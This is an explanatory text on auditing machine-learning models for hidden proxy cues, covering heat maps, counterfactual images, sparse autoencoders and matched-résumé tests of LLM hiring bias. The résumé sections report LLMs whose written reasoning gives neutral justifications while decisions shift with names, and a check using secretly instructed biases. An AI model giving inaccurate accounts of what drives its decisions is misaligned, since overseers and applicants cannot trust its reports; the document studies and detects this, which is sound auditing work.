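Auditors usually start with a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most affect the score. The simplest kind is a saliency map. If *m*(*x*) is the model's score for image *x*, software calculates ∂*m*/∂*xᵢ* for every pixel *i*, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter, and highlights the pixels with the largest values. Grad-CAM, another common method, takes the features in the last layer that still has a spatial layout, weights each by its effect on the score, adds them up and stretches the resulting coarse grid over the image. For models that use tabular data, similar methods assign each column a share of the score.

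Heat maps work best when the cue is a small, separate object. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built COVID-19 detectors the way other researchers had, by combining 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, mostly from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from one American hospital. Any difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly. The heat maps often highlighted left-right markers, whose style differed between the sources, and arrows drawn on the published images. They also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which are harder to interpret. DeGrave and colleagues suspected that staff had positioned the patients differently.

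A saliency map doesn't reveal what a cue is if the cue is spread across the image. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, demonstrated this with age, which everyone can recognise. They trained a network to estimate age from police mugshots and made a saliency map of one face. The map highlighted almost everything, because age affects almost every part of a face.

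Heat maps also don't show how a region would have to change to alter the model's output. If a map highlights the jaw, the cue could be a beard, a wide jaw or a shadow, and a viewer will probably settle on whichever seems most plausible.

### Comparing heat maps across a whole dataset

People often inspect heat maps one image at a time, which makes it easy to remember the striking ones. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed a statistical test called OSCAR to replace this. It needs three models: the one under audit, one that predicts the protected attribute, and a baseline trained for the same task as the audited model on data in which the attribute and the outcome are roughly unrelated. The auditor then proceeds as follows:

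1. Make a heat map of every test image for each of the three models.
2. Divide all the images into the same blocks and rank the blocks in each image by their average heat.
3. Take each block's median rank across the images, which gives one ranking per model.
4. Calculate how closely the audited model's ranking matches the attribute model's, after allowing for what each shares with the baseline.

The last step uses a partial correlation. Number the audited model 1, the attribute model 2 and the baseline 3, and let *r*₁₂ be the correlation between the rankings of models 1 and 2. Then

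*r*₁₂.₃ = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁₃*r*₂₃) / √((1 − *r*₁₃²)(1 − *r*₂₃²)).

Suppose the audited and attribute models correlate at 0.6, which looks suspicious, but each correlates at 0.7 with the baseline. After controlling for the baseline, the partial correlation is only 0.22. Most of the agreement comes from all three models relying on similar parts of the image, such as the middle.

Achara and colleagues tested this on shortcuts they had planted. In one chest X-ray experiment, 99.5% of the training images with effusion were of women and 99.5% of those without it were of men. The partial correlation with a model that predicts sex was 0.91 for one type of network and 0.79 for another, and it fell towards zero as they balanced the training data. A probe would have missed this change, because its AUC for sex in the first type of network was 0.92 for the most biased model and 0.91 for the baseline.

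OSCAR also ranks the blocks by how much they contribute to the agreement. One model was trained to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and nearly all the blond people in its training data were women. The highest-ranked blocks for this model were in the lower part of the face. Achara and colleagues reduced the weight of the blocks linked to sex and increased the weight of those linked to hair, which raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy from 21% to 75%. When they applied the same weights in the wrong places, it stayed at 21% on average. On chest X-rays, correctly placed weights raised the lowest group accuracy only from 26% to 30% for one type of network, and slightly lowered it for the other. The signs of sex seem to be spread across the chest, so there is no small region whose weight can be reduced to remove them.

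The test has other weaknesses. Someone must already suspect an attribute to train a model to predict it, and two models can rely on the same block for different reasons. A shortcut that holds in 99.5% of cases is also easy to detect, because a model trained on such data is nearly a sex classifier. The p-values are probably too small, because they come from shuffling the blocks as if they were independent. Grad-CAM starts from a coarse grid (7 by 7 cells in one of the networks), so many neighbouring blocks contain nearly the same information.

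### Changing an image until the score changes

An auditor can also generate counterfactuals, which are versions of an image changed as little as possible to get a different score from the model. Viewers compare these with the original image and describe what changed.

Simply adjusting pixels in the direction of the gradient doesn't work. When Ludwig and Mullainathan tried this with the age model, the estimated age went up but the result no longer looked like a face. They needed a second model that produces only realistic faces, and used a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, which turns a list of numbers *z* into an image *G*(*z*), and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Each improves by training against the other. The auditor can then change *z* in small steps of size *η*:

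*z* → *z* + *η*∇*m*(*G*(*z*)),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to *z*. After hundreds of steps the face is still realistic but has a much higher score.

DeGrave and colleagues trained GANs to make X-rays of patients without COVID-19 resemble those of patients with it, and the reverse. The GANs often added or removed left-right markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. They also made the lungs cloudier, which is a real sign of the disease. But the GANs had learned the differences between two collections of X-rays, so they could have changed features that the COVID-19 detector ignored.

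DeGrave and colleagues ran a more convincing, direct experiment in which they swapped the markers between two X-rays, one from each group. The scores moved in the expected direction, and the change was significantly larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the score. The detectors lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals, and some of what remained may have come from cues, such as sex, that work across hospitals.

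### How strangers named what judges respond to

The most thorough attempt to name a tacit cue concerns judges in the United States, who decide soon after an arrest whether the defendant will await trial in jail or at home. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network to predict this decision from mugshots taken in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. Its AUC was only 0.625, but detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between defendants in the top and bottom quarters of its predictions. By comparison, they differed by 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

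Age, sex, race, skin colour, facial traits from earlier psychology research and the intuition of ordinary people together explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. When people saw two real mugshots and guessed which defendant the judge had jailed, they were right 51.4% of the time.

The researchers had paid volunteers with no stake in the answer name the feature in the altered faces. They didn't name it themselves because an imaginative person can find a pattern in almost anything, a danger they call the Rorschach test problem, after the inkblot test. They first tried the method on age. The volunteers picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

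The GAN produced pairs of faces with predicted detention risks of about 13% and 41%. Fifty-four people each saw 50 pairs, guessed which face had the higher risk and learned the answer after each guess. Their accuracy began close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. When asked how the faces differed, nearly 40% described how well groomed the person was. Another 343 people then rated 32,881 real mugshots for grooming on a nine-point scale. Defendants rated as better groomed had lower predicted risk, so the description held for real photographs as well as generated ones.

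To find a second feature, Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a new network on pairs of jailed and released defendants matched on grooming and skin tone. The network could no longer use grooming to tell the two apart, so the altered faces had to differ in some other way. This time about 22% of the comments described how heavy or full the face was. Defendants with heavier faces were more likely to be released.

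| Features | Variation in the network's predictions that they explain |
|---|---|
| Grooming | 2.5% |
| Heavy face | 3.8% |
| Both | 6.0% |
| Previously known features and people's guesses | 22.3% |
| All of these together | 27.3% |

Both features were new to the research literature, and 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society rarely mentioned either. But named features still left almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Some of it may be noise in the network's predictions, and further rounds might have explained more. Each round needs defendants matched on everything already found, so matches will eventually run out.

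### Experts and generated medical images

Ordinary volunteers can describe a face but probably not a mole. In the 2023 paper *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues had two dermatologists do the describing. They audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. Two of the classifiers were publicly available smartphone apps. For each classifier, a generator produced two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. Earlier generators could also change features that did not affect the score, so the team modified the training to discourage this.

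The dermatologists separately examined thousands of images in random order, without knowing the scores. The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. Other differences were in the surrounding skin, including hair, brown spots, skin texture and a pink tint. Brown spots and skin texture can reveal a patient's age. In ordinary photographs, the second most common difference was in the color of the surrounding skin, which was consistently darker in the malignant version. Heat maps would probably have missed most of these cues because the cues overlap or extend across the whole image.

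These counts depend partly on how often a cue occurs in the photographs, how easily the generator can draw it and how readily a dermatologist notices it, so they don't measure how strongly each cue affects a score. A subtle cue with a large effect could rank low.

Several things may change at once in such image pairs, and viewers will tend to name the most noticeable. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang and colleagues address this by training the generator to learn separate attributes that affect the classifier's score, so that they can increase or decrease one at a time. They applied the method to eight prediction tasks, using retinal photographs, photographs of the front of the eye and chest X-rays. One task was predicting race from chest X-rays.

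A panel from several disciplines then suggests what each attribute might be. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* recommends that the panel consider social causes as well as biological ones. This is sensible because a cardiologist who sees a heart grow larger from one image to the next may think of heart disease, while someone who knows how the wards work may think of portable X-ray machines, which make hearts look larger. The panel's answers are hypotheses for later research to test.

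Newer generators make more convincing images. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* uses diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise. These models can add signs of disease to an image of a healthy retina while preserving the blood vessels and optic disc that identify the patient, and specialists found the results realistic. But even when an image is realistic, the difference that people name may not be what changed the score.

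### Sparse autoencoders

The methods so far work from the image. A sparse autoencoder works from the model's internal features, which are hard to read because each number in a layer usually responds to several unrelated things. It rewrites the layer's list of numbers, *h*, as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *zₙdₙ*.

Here *b* is a constant, the *d*s are directions that the autoencoder learns, and the *z*s measure how strongly each direction is present in an image. The "top-k" version keeps only the *k* largest *z*s and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the sum as close to *h* as possible. An auditor can collect the images in which one direction is strongest, guess what they have in common, and delete the direction to see whether the model's decisions change. This method has an advantage over probes and OSCAR because the auditor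 doesn't have to suspect a particular attribute first.

Sharma notes that in earlier studies, top-k autoencoders recovered biological concepts from a model of pathology slides but performed worse than linear probes on safety tasks. Sharma therefore used them only as a diagnostic aid.

One likely reason is that a probe trains on labels for the attribute, while an autoencoder trains to reproduce *h*. If a cue accounts for a thousandth of the variation in *h*, the autoencoder can omit it with almost no increase in error, even if that cue determines who gets a loan. It can also split one cue among several directions, each too weak to notice. People still have to name the directions by looking at examples, so the Rorschach problem remains. For now, an auditor can use autoencoders to suggest cues but shouldn't conclude that a model has no hidden proxies because the search found none.

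### Testing a proposed name

A name that several people agree on is still only a hypothesis. To test it, an auditor can:

1. Write the name as an instruction that a stranger could follow, such as "rate how well groomed this person is from 1 to 9".
2. Have people who have seen neither the altered pairs nor the model's scores rate real inputs. If software can measure the cue, use that instead.
3. Check that the ratings predict the model's score.
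4. Control for the ratings, along with any cues already known, and measure how much of the model's signal remains.
5. Where possible, change the cue alone and see whether the score moves.

Step 4 is the residual test. Ludwig and Mullainathan's figures show how it works, with the judges' real decisions as the outcome.

| What the regression controls for | Rise in detention rate for each 10-point rise in predicted risk |
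|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.0 points |
| Known features and people's guesses | 6.2 points |
| Those plus grooming and heavy face | 5.8 points |

By this measure, 84% of the network's signal remains after all the controls. By another measure, about half remains. The network alone explains 3.3% of the variation in judges' decisions, but adding it to all the named features raises the total by 1.7 percentage points, from 2.2% to 3.9%. The two measures are consistent because the controls remove 27% of the variation in the network's predictions and also weaken the link between the remaining variation and the decisions (0.84² × 0.73 ≈ 0.51). An auditor should report both measures, because a company could otherwise choose whichever suited it.

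For a suspected proxy, the auditor should also test how well the model's scores predict the protected attribute. Suppose a hiring model's scores separate men from women with an AUC of 0.70. If the AUC falls to 0.5 among applicants with the same value of the named cue, that cue accounts for the separation. If it falls only to 0.68, the auditor has not yet identified the main proxy. Sharma's matched pairs held age constant in a similar way.

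Poor measurement can make a correct name look weak. Two people's grooming ratings of the same mugshot correlated at only 0.14. Averaging helps, and the photographs used for the test had about 10.8 ratings each. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of *k* ratings with correlation *r* is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

which gives 0.64. Dividing by this raises the share of the predictions that grooming explains from 2.5% to about 3.9%. Noisy ratings therefore explain only a small part of the shortfall.

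### Plausible names for the wrong thing

A wrong name can pass the residual test if it correlates with the real cue. For example, grooming might stand in for poverty, drug use or poor mental health. Ludwig and Mullainathan had people rate the mugshots for wealth and mental health, and used drug arrests as a sign of drug use. After they controlled for these, grooming and heavy face still predicted the decisions. This is reassuring, but the controls are weak because strangers can't judge mental health very well from a mugshot.

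They also asked volunteers to play the judge, using faces altered at random to look more or less well-groomed and more or less heavy. The volunteers were more likely to jail defendants whose faces looked less well-groomed or less heavy. This is evidence that such features can influence people, but it is weaker evidence about real judges, who see the defendant and much else.

An auditor can test a suspected cue directly by changing it in the model's inputs and recording the new scores. The dermatologists in the melanoma study saw a pinker background in many of the generated pairs, which could have meant inflamed skin or a change in lighting. DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of 20,260 whole photographs and scored them again. Making the photographs pinker lowered one classifier's melanoma score by as much as 0.17 and raised another's. Both effects were in the same direction as those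 the dermatologists had seen in the generated pairs. The experiment changed only the colour balance, so a different camera or lamp could change a patient's result.

"Darker surrounding skin" is a harder case because the phrase covered several changes. The darkening was sometimes next to the lesion, which made the lesion look bigger, sometimes in a shadow, and sometimes across all the skin. Only darkening across all the skin would suggest that the classifier scores dark-skinned patients as more likely to have cancer. The competition-style classifier responded most often to darker surrounding skin, and its training images showed only light skin. An auditor who reported the phrase without separating these changes could accuse a model of using race when it was responding to shadows, or fail to notice that it was using race. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest that language models might eventually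 name the cues, but those names would need the same checks.

### What an auditor can conclude without a name

Some cues may have no name, and Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that a procedure relying on people to describe the difference can't produce a concept that nobody has yet. The generator also limits the search, because viewers can't name a difference it can't draw.

An unnamed cue can also be legitimate. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite work by Pierson and colleagues on a model that predicts knee pain from X-rays better than clinicians do. The model apparently detects physical damage that doctors do not yet understand, and the researchers could not isolate the damage. Rejecting every model with an unnamed cue would mean losing discoveries like this one.

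An auditor who cannot name the cue can still use matched tests and erasure to establish that a model relies on age or race. The auditor can also report which explanations failed and how much each accounted for, as Gichoya and colleagues did for race in chest X-rays.

Nobody can predict how the model will behave at a new hospital without knowing what the cue is, so each hospital has to repeat the reliance tests on its own patients, and again whenever it changes its equipment.

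## Testing hiring models with matched applications

An auditor can alter a résumé far more precisely than they can alter an X-ray. To find out whether a hiring model responds to a hobby, for example, the auditor copies an application, changes the hobby in the copy and runs the model on both. Nothing else differs, so any consistent difference in the results must come from the hobby. Many hiring models are now large language models (LLMs), which read the whole résumé as text.

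Social scientists tested employers this way long before they tested software. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers sent more than 83,000 applications and found that distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. An employer who received 40 copies of the same résumé would become suspicious, but a model can process each copy in a separate session.

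In 2014, Amazon began building an experimental recruiting tool that learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Engineers made it neutral to the terms they had found, but they could not guarantee that it would not discriminate in other ways, and Amazon had dropped the project by early 2017.

### How to run the test

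1. Collect real or realistic applications for the job.
2. Write the edit, such as "netball team" in place of "basketball team", and check that nothing else has changed.
3. Check that readers associate the new wording with the group in question.
4. Run the model on each version. If it compares two applications side by side, run it again with the order swapped, in case it favours whichever comes first.
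5. Submit some identical copies twice, to see how much the results vary by chance.
6. Compare the versions of each application with each other, then average the differences.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model reads 1,000 résumés in a man's and a woman's version. It makes the same decision on both versions of 900 of them. It accepts only the man's version of 65 and only the woman's version of 35. The gap in acceptance rates is (65 − 35)/1,000, or 3 percentage points. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired decisions, uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. If *b* and *c* are the two counts, the statistic is

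(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*),

which here is 900/100 = 9. A gap this large would arise by chance about three times in 1,000.

Pairing also saves a great deal of data. If the decision changes in a share *f* of pairs and the true gap is *δ*, an auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% level needs about

*n* = 7.85 (*f* − *δ*²) / *δ*²

pairs. With *f* = 0.10 and *δ* = 0.03, that is about 865 pairs. An auditor who compared unrelated men and women, with about half of each group accepted, would need roughly 4,350 people in each group, and would still have to rule out differences in their qualifications.

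### Résumés without names

Employers often remove names before screening, hoping the model will ignore sex and ethnicity. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested how much the rest of the résumé reveals about them. They collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore and had an LLM write one résumé for each, with small weaknesses so that its score could rise. They then made copies of each résumé and added four lines about languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The lines suggested a man or a woman who was Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian, with five variations for each of these eight groups. Including the original, this gave 41 résumés for each job and 4,100 in all. None had a name, and the work history was identical in all versions for the same job.

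For instance, a version meant to suggest an Indian man listed English and Tamil, the cricket team, sports coaching for underprivileged youths, and console gaming. One meant to suggest a Chinese woman listed English and Mandarin, the Girl Guides, visits to an elderly day-care centre, and baking.

Tan and colleagues used F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, to measure how well LLMs could guess the intended group. If *P* is the share of a model's guesses of "Malay" that are right, and *R* is the share of Malay résumés that it labels as Malay, then its F1 for that group is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The researchers averaged F1 across groups. The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender.

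To see which lines mattered, they removed them one at a time. These are the results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash:

| Lines left on the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages only | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.47 |
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |

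The language line was enough to reveal ethnicity. Removing it cut the score from about 0.97 to 0.13, but the other three lines had already been removed, so the experiment does not show that an employer could hide ethnicity by deleting languages alone. A résumé that still mentioned volunteering at a mosque or a temple would probably reveal it. No single line was enough to reveal gender, but each additional line improved the guess.

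These cues are not themselves tacit. When 32 working professionals in Singapore saw all four lines, they identified gender with an F1 of 0.96 and ethnicity with an F1 of 1.00. But nobody can tell from the résumé how much weight a model gives those lines when it chooses whom to interview.

Tan and colleagues ran two tests of this on 18 LLMs. In the first, the model compared each edited résumé with the original and chose the stronger candidate or declared a tie. The gap in win rates between the best and worst of the eight groups averaged 6.5 percentage points. In the second, the model scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group's versions reached the top score for the job. The average gap in this test was 6.3 points.

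Even without bias, one of the eight groups would rank first by chance, so whether the order is consistent across models matters as much as the size of the gap. The order was fairly consistent. Chinese men had an average rank of 1.3 out of 8 in the direct comparisons and 2.3 in the scoring. Chinese and Caucasian versions generally did best and Indian and Malay versions worst, with Malay women last in the scoring.

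The paper also reports how far each model was from treating all versions alike, but the gaps between groups are better evidence of bias. In the scoring test, the versions reached the top score only about 30% of the time on average, when equal treatment would have produced 100%. This measure counts any change in the score, even if it is only one point and the changes have no consistent direction, so it partly reflects how erratic the models are. In the direct comparisons, edited versions for every ethnicity beat the original on average, probably because the original had no section on languages and interests.

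The lines could be relevant to the job, since a robotics club suggests technical interest and Mandarin is useful in a country where about three-quarters of people are Chinese. Tan and colleagues excluded jobs that required a particular language, and found the same order of ethnic groups in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. They also tested four models on résumés that differed only in the language line. The Chinese version had the highest win rate in all four, though the gap between the best and worst languages ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 points across models. This rules out robotics clubs as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out the usefulness of Mandarin, which an employer might value without requiring it.

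Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce the gap. When the prompt asked for two or three sentences of reasons before the decision, the average gap rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring. Some models became fairer and others less fair, and the researchers found no significant trend in either direction in any of their tests. Employers therefore can't rely on written reasons as a safeguard, but the experiment doesn't establish that they generally widen the gap.

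### Adding a real company to the prompt

A model can pass a matched test with a simple prompt but fail it when the prompt looks more like a real hiring task. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on real résumés, with the names changed to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate and an instruction not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates between these groups were close to zero, as earlier studies had found.

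Karvonen and Marks then added the name of a company such as Meta or General Motors, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, the gap between Black and white candidates grew from 2 to 11 points. Meta's page contains language about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have explained why the gaps favoured these groups, but the gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted it.

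The results also depended on the form of the answer. With Meta's description in the prompt, three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, then came back when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10%. An auditor therefore has to test the exact prompt the employer uses, and test again whenever it changes.

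Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the problem. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had another LLM review it, and found no model that mentioned race or gender as a factor. They looked most closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. The model justified both decisions in neutral terms, such as the candidate's experience.

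The researchers also tried removing the information inside the models. As with the erasure of age from retinal features, they found a direction, *u*, that separated the groups in the model's internal features. But instead of deleting everything along that direction, they moved every candidate to the midpoint between the two groups:

*v′* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

Here *v* is the list of features at one layer, and *b* is the midpoint. If one group averages 2 along *u* and the other averages 6, the edit puts everybody at 4. Deleting the direction would put everybody at 0, a value that might have been rare in training. In early trials, deleting it left some models unable to give usable answers.

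The edit brought every gap below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by up to 3.7 points, though by half a point or less for two of the four models. Karvonen and Marks had learned the directions from a separate set of artificial examples that mostly signalled race by name. Yet the edit also shrank gaps when the résumés signalled race only through an alumni network, such as that of Morehouse College, a historically Black college, or Emory University. This is good evidence that the models were responding to race and not to the prestige of the college. The edit also tests whether a model relies on race, but it requires access to the model's internals, which Karvonen and Marks had only for open models and which an employer renting a commercial model lacks.

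### Separating the name from the wording

When several cues change together, a matched test can show that they affect the result as a group, but not which of them is responsible. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in the name and title, the pronouns, a clause about affiliations and languages, and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five LLMs estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior expert with fairness training.

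In both roles, every model gave the men's versions higher average salary estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The gap had the same direction in all six groups. Telling the models to base the salary on the name alone usually widened it.

To separate the name from the wording, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and made all four combinations: a man's or woman's name, title and pronouns, with male-coded or female-coded descriptions. The effect of the name and the effect of the wording then add up to the total gap. These are the results for the ordinary recruiter:

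| Model | Effect of a man's name, title and pronouns | Effect of male-coded wording | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | 1.03% | 0.62% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 2.50% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 3.67% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 3.67% |

For the senior expert, the name had a significant effect only in Llama, while the wording still raised the estimate in all four models. Removing names would therefore leave much of the gap in place. However, some of the wording changes the meaning as well as the tone. In one pair, the man's version said "technical lead" and the woman's said "people manager", jobs that a recruiter could reasonably expect to pay differently. So the effect of the name is better evidence of sex discrimination, though it is usually smaller.

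Differences by race varied much more between models, and Keita and colleagues found a likely reason. They asked four models to identify the group each application was meant to suggest. The models recognised Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but Native American versions only 48% of the time and white versions only 8%. In the remaining cases, they mostly answered that they could not tell. Without this check, an auditor may conclude that race does not affect a model's decisions when the model has only failed to detect the cue.

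These experiments don't support a general claim about whom LLMs favour. In Singapore the models preferred Chinese and Caucasian men, in the American interviews they preferred Black and female candidates, and in the salary estimates they preferred men. The models, tasks and cues all differed, and companies have since released newer models. An audit's result applies only to the model, task and prompt it tested.

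### Searching for cues that nobody suspected

All these tests share a weakness, which is that they cover only the cues that the auditor thought to vary. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, partly automate the search. Their software looks for factors that change a model's decisions but that the model does not give as reasons:

1. It groups the applications by similarity and shows 30 of them to an LLM, which suggests factors that might influence the decision.
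2. For each factor, an LLM writes instructions for adding it to an application and for removing it, and the software produces both versions of many applications.
3. Another LLM discards factors whose edits change something else as well. This removed 42% of the suggestions.
4. The model under audit decides on both versions, and the software applies McNemar's test to the decisions that changed.
5. If the model cited the factor as a reason in more than 30% of the responses where its decision changed, the software drops the factor.
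6. It repeats the test on larger and larger samples, and stops early when the answer is clear.

Testing many factors makes false alarms more likely, so the software divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of factors. With 30 factors, a result counts only if its probability of arising by chance is below 0.0017. The invented 3-point gap described above, with a probability of about 0.003, would count if only one factor were tested, but not if 30 were. The method will therefore miss some real but small effects.

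Arcuschin and colleagues applied the software to seven LLMs, using 1,336 résumés for a software engineering job. It found preferences that the models did not mention, for women in five models and for Black candidates in five, mostly of 3 to 5 percentage points. These results agree with those of Karvonen and Marks, who used the same résumés but chose the attributes by hand. Nobody had asked about languages, and the job description did not mention them, but the software also found that one model, QwQ-32B, accepted candidates 4 percentage points more often when they spoke Spanish. A follow-up test suggested that ethnicity or culture played a part, and not only the ability to speak a second language. In loan applications, three of the models favoured applicants who showed signs of proficiency in English.

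To check the software, the researchers instructed a model to favour or disfavour particular factors, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. The software detected 85% of the secret biases, correctly identified the direction of each one it detected, and correctly excluded all the open ones.

A model that writes "likely underrepresented minority based on name" and then changes its decision is still using race, so an audit of proxies should include factors that the model mentions openly. One of the seven models, Grok 4.1 Fast, often commented on candidates' demographics, so the software dropped many factors for that model that it reported for others. An auditor should use the same search but keep every factor that changes decisions, and record separately whether the model mentions it.

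The search also depends on which factors the first LLM suggests. These are factors that already have names, such as gender, tone or fluency in Spanish, and someone must be able to write an instruction for adding them. A tacit cue has no name, and nobody can write an instruction for adding it. If a model responded to a slight habit of punctuation that is more common among older applicants, an LLM might not suggest it, and all the matched versions would share it. The auditor can widen the search by adding suggestions from recruiters and rejected applicants. The auditor can also test several cues together, because a model might not respond to any of four hobbies alone but still respond to all four at once.

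### Personality scores from faces

Matched applications are even harder to make with photographs, because a face has no separate lines to edit. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) used software to estimate the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) of 96,000 MBA graduates from photographs, mostly from LinkedIn. These estimates, which they call the Photo Big 5, predicted the rank of the graduates' business schools, their pay and their later careers about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did, and had little connection with their test scores.

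In an earlier draft, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) ranked people by how far their scores pointed towards higher pay, then compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth.

| Difference in pay in the first job after the MBA | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom fifths of the personality score, allowing only for graduation year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| The same, after all controls | 4.3% | 4.7% |
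| Black and white graduates, in the model with all controls | 3.5% | 7.3% |

The score still predicted pay after controls that included race, age, attractiveness, business school and features of the photograph, such as blur, glasses and smiling. On the statistical account of a proxy, the score therefore does not predict pay only through race. For men, the pay difference associated with the score was also larger than the 1.4% associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in attractiveness. But most of the variation in careers remained unexplained, whichever predictors the researchers used.

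Software also estimated race and attractiveness, so the controls for them are weaker than they appear. The researchers compared the software's race labels with what students at several top business schools had reported about themselves. The correlation was 0.77 for being Black, which leaves about 40% of the variation in self-reported identity uncontrolled (1 − 0.77² ≈ 0.41), and only 0.51 for being Hispanic. Some of the score's remaining predictive power could therefore come from race. The pay figures are also estimates, which a data company calculated from job titles, employers, locations and seniority. The score therefore predicts what people in similar jobs earn, not what these graduates were paid.

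Even a perfect control for race would not show that the score measures personality. Kachur and colleagues, who developed the software, trained it on volunteers' photographs and questionnaire answers. In their tests, its scores correlated with people's own answers at only 0.14 to 0.36, so the scores accounted for 2% to 13% of the variation. Gizmodo objected that none of the MBA graduates had taken a personality test that could confirm the scores.

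In *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) had already criticised Kachur and colleagues' work as a revival of physiognomy, the old practice of judging character from the face. They object that researchers in the field treat a model's accuracy as proof of their theory that character and facial structure have a common cause. McGill Office for Science and Society's *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense* likewise blames the return of physiognomy on "fatally flawed research". The objection to the theory is strong because a photograph also records grooming, expression and how much someone spent on a photographer, any of which could predict a questionnaire answer even if facial structure had no link to character.

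Even if the objection is right, the score is still linked to careers. For a hiring audit, the more worrying possibility is that the score predicts careers because employers already treat people differently based on their faces. If recruiters prefer a certain look, people who have it will earn more, and a model trained to predict success will learn the recruiters' preference. Guenzel and colleagues allow for something close to this when they list other people's reactions to a face among the possible links between faces and personality.

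The researchers say their work is not an argument for using such scores in hiring, and they call reading personality from faces statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form". They think discrimination by race or sex may not be the most pressing concern, because a company can adjust an algorithm to select equally from each group. It is harder to say whether an employer may choose one white man over another because of their faces. In an article by Knowledge at Wharton, Guenzel adds that people who work to change their personalities might get no credit for it, because the change would not show on their faces.

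An auditor cannot make a matched pair by changing "conscientiousness" in a photograph without changing anything else. An image generator could alter the face until the score rose, as Ludwig and Mullainathan did with mugshots, but it might also make the person look older, richer or whiter. Two other tests can partly substitute for a matched pair. The auditor can compare real applicants who report the same race, sex and age, and test whether the score still predicts how well they do the job, which is a better target than pay. The auditor can also score several photographs of the same person. Guenzel and colleagues did this for 273 graduates, using two photographs of each taken about eight years apart on average. Graduates whose first photographs scored one point apart differed by an average of only 0.57 to 0.69 points in the second, depending on the trait. If a new photograph can move an applicant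 across the cut-off, the employer is selecting partly on the photograph.

### Hiring cases in court

Applicants sometimes run a matched test without meaning to do research. The tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected a woman who applied with her real date of birth, then offered her an interview when she sent the same application with a more recent date of birth. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued, alleging that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000. The rule used age directly, so changing the date of birth was enough to reveal it.

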